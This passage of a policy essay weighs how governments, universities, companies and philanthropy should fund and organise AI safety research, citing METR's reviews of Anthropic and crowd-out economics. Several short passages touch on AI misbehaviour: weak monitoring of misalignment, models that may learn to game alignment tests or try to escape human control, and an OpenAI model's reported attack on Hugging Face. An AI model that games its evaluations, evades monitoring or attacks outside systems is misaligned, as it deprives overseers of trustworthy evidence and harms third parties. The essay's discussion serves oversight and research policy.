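But the computing power available to public funders is small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, up from 103,000 two years earlier. About half went to research and training and the rest to serving customers. If renting an H100 cost $2 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 5,700 of them for a year, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI used for research and training. Renting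 a third of that research capacity, the share Bengio and Hinton's group proposed for budgets, would mean more than 280,000 chips and cost about $5 billion a year at the same price.

Researchers can run many useful experiments on a few dozen chips, such as studying how a small model represents a fact or whether one program can catch another cheating. They need many more chips to test whether a method still works on the largest models, and the number manufacturers have made limits what any budget can buy.

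In the short run, then, large amounts of computing power for safety research have to come from some other use. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers, while a regulator limits both the service customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking computing power from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives but also makes customers wait longer for better services. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the new capabilities.

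In Gan's simulations, a programme that took computing power from customers, most of it early on, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research. They depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research produces usable knowledge, which Jones also had to guess.

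## Who should do AI safety research: governments, universities or companies

AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all study AI safety, often with one another's money and former staff. Companies have the most access to the AI systems being studied, but outside researchers are freer to publish what they find and to spend years on problems that no customer would pay to solve. A government has to decide which of these advantages matters more for the work it wants done.

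### What companies do best

A frontier AI company has models that outsiders may not see for months. It also has records of how it trained them, which can show when a fault appeared and what caused it. Its researchers can test a safety method on the company's own chips and, if it works, use it in the next model. A university group with the same method has to publish it and hope a company adopts it.

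Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit that chose to stay outside the AI companies, acknowledges that joining one would have solved its problems with security, getting access to models and seeing how they are trained. It pays well above nonprofit and academic rates but will not match the shares that leading companies give their staff.

Companies use only a small part of this capacity for safety, judging by a rough estimate that the three leading companies have 85 technical safety staff. Resolution believes that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Researchers typically find a fault, adjust the training and check whether the fault is gone. This often works, but it does not show when the repair will fail.

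Resolution wants more theory, including an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train real models so that those assumptions are closer to being true.

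Resolution competes with the companies for researchers, so its low opinion of their work is not neutral. But its leader, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A company about to release a model also has a reason to prefer a fix that works now. It may be right to prefer one, since Resolution admits that all of its own approaches could fail.

### Evidence that companies keep private

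Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and keeps a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

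Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

METR then got much deeper access and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

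Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is partly public-spirited, because a faster race could be more dangerous for everyone, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same cuts. An outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular cut. A public body with a legal right to the evidence could decide for itself what to withhold. When companies registered recombinant DNA projects with NIH, its advisory committee considered their secrets in closed session.

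METR is private, so its reviews show the value of independent evaluation rather than of government evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointing out that METR shares a building with some AI company staff, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges wrote before METR published its autumn reviews, which show that it can reach conclusions a company would not welcome. The point about authority still holds, because METR could not have made Anthropic change anything.

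Secrecy also slows safety research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Researchers cannot turn private judgments into a standard, because nobody else can check them. This is a strong argument for university research and for public grants that require publication. It applies less to findings that would help an attacker or help a developer move faster.

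### Does public money replace private research?

Public money achieves little if it only pays for work companies would have done anyway. Economists have looked for this problem since the 1950s, though not in AI safety.

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results, most of them about government contracts with companies. In 11 of the 33, public money replaced private spending on balance. This happened in 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or smaller units, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. Part of that difference may not reflect a real effect of public funding on private research. Public money can raise scientists' wages, so companies pay more for the same research and appear to be doing more of it. A promising technology also attracts public and private money at the same time,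 even if neither causes the other. David and colleagues warned that counting results could not settle the question, because none came from a properly designed experiment.

Later economists found better ways to separate cause from coincidence. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used quirks in NIH's peer-review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million in NIH grants led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. This supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that NIH funding increased patents, but patent counts do not show whether the funding displaced private spending.

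*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) measures how government-funded research affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries in developed countries and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The paper therefore uses changes in predicted defence research spending, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research.

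The size of that effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend. Suppose a government spends $100 million on research in a field and companies spend $400 million. Another $10 million of public money would bring in $20 million to $24 million of private money. If companies spent only $20 million, the same increase would bring in little more than $1 million.

Much AI safety research probably resembles the second case. Companies have little reason to pay for tools that help outsiders check their claims, so public money for those tools will neither displace nor attract much private spending. Public money is more likely to crowd out private spending on work that companies can sell. ARIA avoided one instance of this when it cancelled its £18 million competition.

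Timing also limits the comparison. In one of the studies that David and colleagues reviewed, public medical research led drug companies to spend more on their own research, but only after six to eight years. AI companies will have replaced their models many times by then. The effect on wages, by contrast, could come quickly in a field with so few trained people. If public safety research leads AI companies to invest more, they may use the money to make their systems more capable, which a safety programme should not count as a success, even though economists would.

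### Access, pay and people who leave

A public laboratory can study only the models it has access to. AISI sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them, but most university groups do not see them. Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay out of general use for long periods. Companies may refuse to share them with a group that lacks strong security, or may be unable to share them if others also have a say in the decision. A professor with four students cannot spread the cost of security over many projects the way a laboratory of sixty people can.

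Permission to use a model also has limited value by itself. Someone who can only send it requests can test how it behaves, but interpretability researchers need to see and change what happens inside it, and anyone investigating how a fault developed needs the training records as well. Companies guard these records most closely because a rival could learn the most from them.

Governments also find it hard to keep good researchers. Three of Resolution's seven founders, including Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, came from the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and more of the team planned to follow. According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving agreed to give the nonprofit $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and need for computing power. The full grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the £27 million in the Alignment Project's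 first round, and the guaranteed part alone is about three times the size of that round. Resolution and its funder took six weeks to get from a first conversation to a confirmed grant, while AISI took more than six months to choose its winners.

That comparison is a little unfair to AISI, which had to judge hundreds of applications from strangers and spread its money over many projects, while Coefficient Giving put a large sum into one group with a track record. The researchers' move may also be good for the field, because they now have more money and plan to publish most of their work. But the British government lost some of the people best able to judge alignment proposals, and it can't replace them just by raising next year's budget.

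Resolution concedes that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers for others. It does not plan to hire people who still need close supervision, which leaves most of the training to universities.

Supporters of public research often say it offers continuity. A university can keep a professor on one problem for decades, although Daniel Murfet, another of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in mathematics for alignment research. Governments have been much less reliable, as Britain's retreat from a second round of the Alignment Project shows. Companies can disband a safety team suddenly, as OpenAI did in 2024. Continuity therefore depends more on long contracts than on whether a government, university or company signs them.

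### Safety research that depends on AI shares

Philanthropy can pay more than governments and decide faster, but a growing share of it may come from fortunes made in AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and only part of the money would go to safety. Anthropic had filed the necessary papers with US regulators by 27 October, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

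Resolution hopes to raise more from this source. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face, already depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, or $500 million. If the shares lose half their value, its annual giving falls to $250 million. The models already in use would be just as dangerous, and the companies might meanwhile be cutting their own safety teams. A finding that a leading model was unsafe to sell could itself cause such a fall, so the foundation would be paying for research that could shrink its own budget. This could affect which proposals its managers favor, even if they are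 honest.

A foundation can reduce the problem by selling its shares early and promising grants for several years. But founders may not be free to sell at once, and a large sale can lower the share price. Public funding is useful even if it is smaller, because tax revenue depends less on two or three companies. However, ministers who see philanthropists giving billions may conclude that the field no longer needs public money.

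### Military sponsors and corporate donors

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military competition is lowering safety standards for AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

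Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They also accuse the field of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from engineering while dropping the strict tests behind them. If they are right, AI Forge, whose sponsors are nearly all defence and intelligence agencies, could show that systems meet a standard nobody outside those agencies chose.

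A defender of military funding can reply that soldiers are often the first to suffer when a weapon fails, and that the US armed forces have long had strict safety-engineering standards, which Khlaaf and Myers West themselves want to preserve. Whoever sets a limit will need reliable measurements to apply it, and AI Forge funds research on such measurements. The nuclear precedent is also less favourable than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because outside critics had to force a public hearing on emergency cooling. The arms-race objection is a good reason to let civilian bodies decide how much risk is acceptable and to fund some of the research outside the defence agencies, but it does not show that those agencies should stop funding their own.

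Corporate donations raise a different worry, that companies will shape the research governments later use to regulate them. OpenAI is already a large donor to the Alignment Project. On 15 October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain, or $50 million a year for five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $50 million would keep about 2,850 running all year, which is a lot for a university. But a group that relies on the gift may hesitate to study ways of tracking AI chips or limiting their use, even if NVIDIA never mentions the subject.

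Refusing such gifts would leave many researchers unable to do large experiments. A public funder can accept the money and still limit the donor's influence by pooling it with other funds, collecting several years' worth in advance and having independent experts choose the projects. Donors should not be able to block publication, as Anthropic could with METR's October review. These rules still leave subtle pressure on researchers who hope for another gift, so some public money should go to groups that take nothing from AI companies.

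### Grants, laboratories, access rights and levies

Governments could organise the research in several ways, and most of them can be combined.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to universities and nonprofits | Supports many approaches and trains new researchers | Recipients rarely see unreleased models |
| A government laboratory | Can handle secrets and check companies' claims | Competes with companies for staff |
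| A legal right of access for approved researchers | Costs the state little | Someone has to approve researchers and secure the models |
| A levy on AI companies | No company can leave the bill to its rivals | Income rises and falls with the industry |
| An international laboratory | Countries share the cost of computing | Slow to set up |

A legal right of access would probably add the most for its cost, because it would make grants and government laboratories more useful. Access now depends on companies' promises. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company can still choose evaluators it finds agreeable. With a legal right, a public body would choose them, and a company could not cut off a group that had embarrassed it. The law would have to specify the kind of access, since a right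 to send requests to a model would not help interpretability research. It would also have to address leaks, because every additional group with access gives thieves another way in.

A levy would solve the problem of the five firms that each wait for the others to pay. If AI companies together sold $100 billion of services a year, an invented figure, a 0.5 percent levy would raise $500 million, almost four times what the main British and American public programmes cost. Researchers could also criticise a company with less risk to their funding, because it cannot threaten to withhold a tax as it can a donation. Companies might respond by cutting their own safety research. A government could let them deduct that research from the levy, but this would give them a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety, a problem American officials had with nanotechnology. It would be simpler to allow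 no deductions and accept some cuts to company research.

The most ambitious idea is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, whose member countries pay roughly according to their national income. Sharing costs appeals to countries that could not afford enough chips alone. But CERN's members can share almost everything because no commercial rivals bid for its physicists and its results have little military value. A laboratory for AI safety would have neither advantage. To test its methods on the most capable models, it would have to train such models itself, which would add another developer to the race, or borrow them from companies, for which it would need the same right of access as any other laboratory. It would also take time. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008.

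A lighter arrangement would be modelled on the joint German, Japanese and American research on reactor cooling, in which each country contributed a different part. For AI safety, one country could run secure computers, another could develop tests and a third could fund theoretical research. Canada and Australia already do something like this on a small scale by contributing to the Alignment Project.
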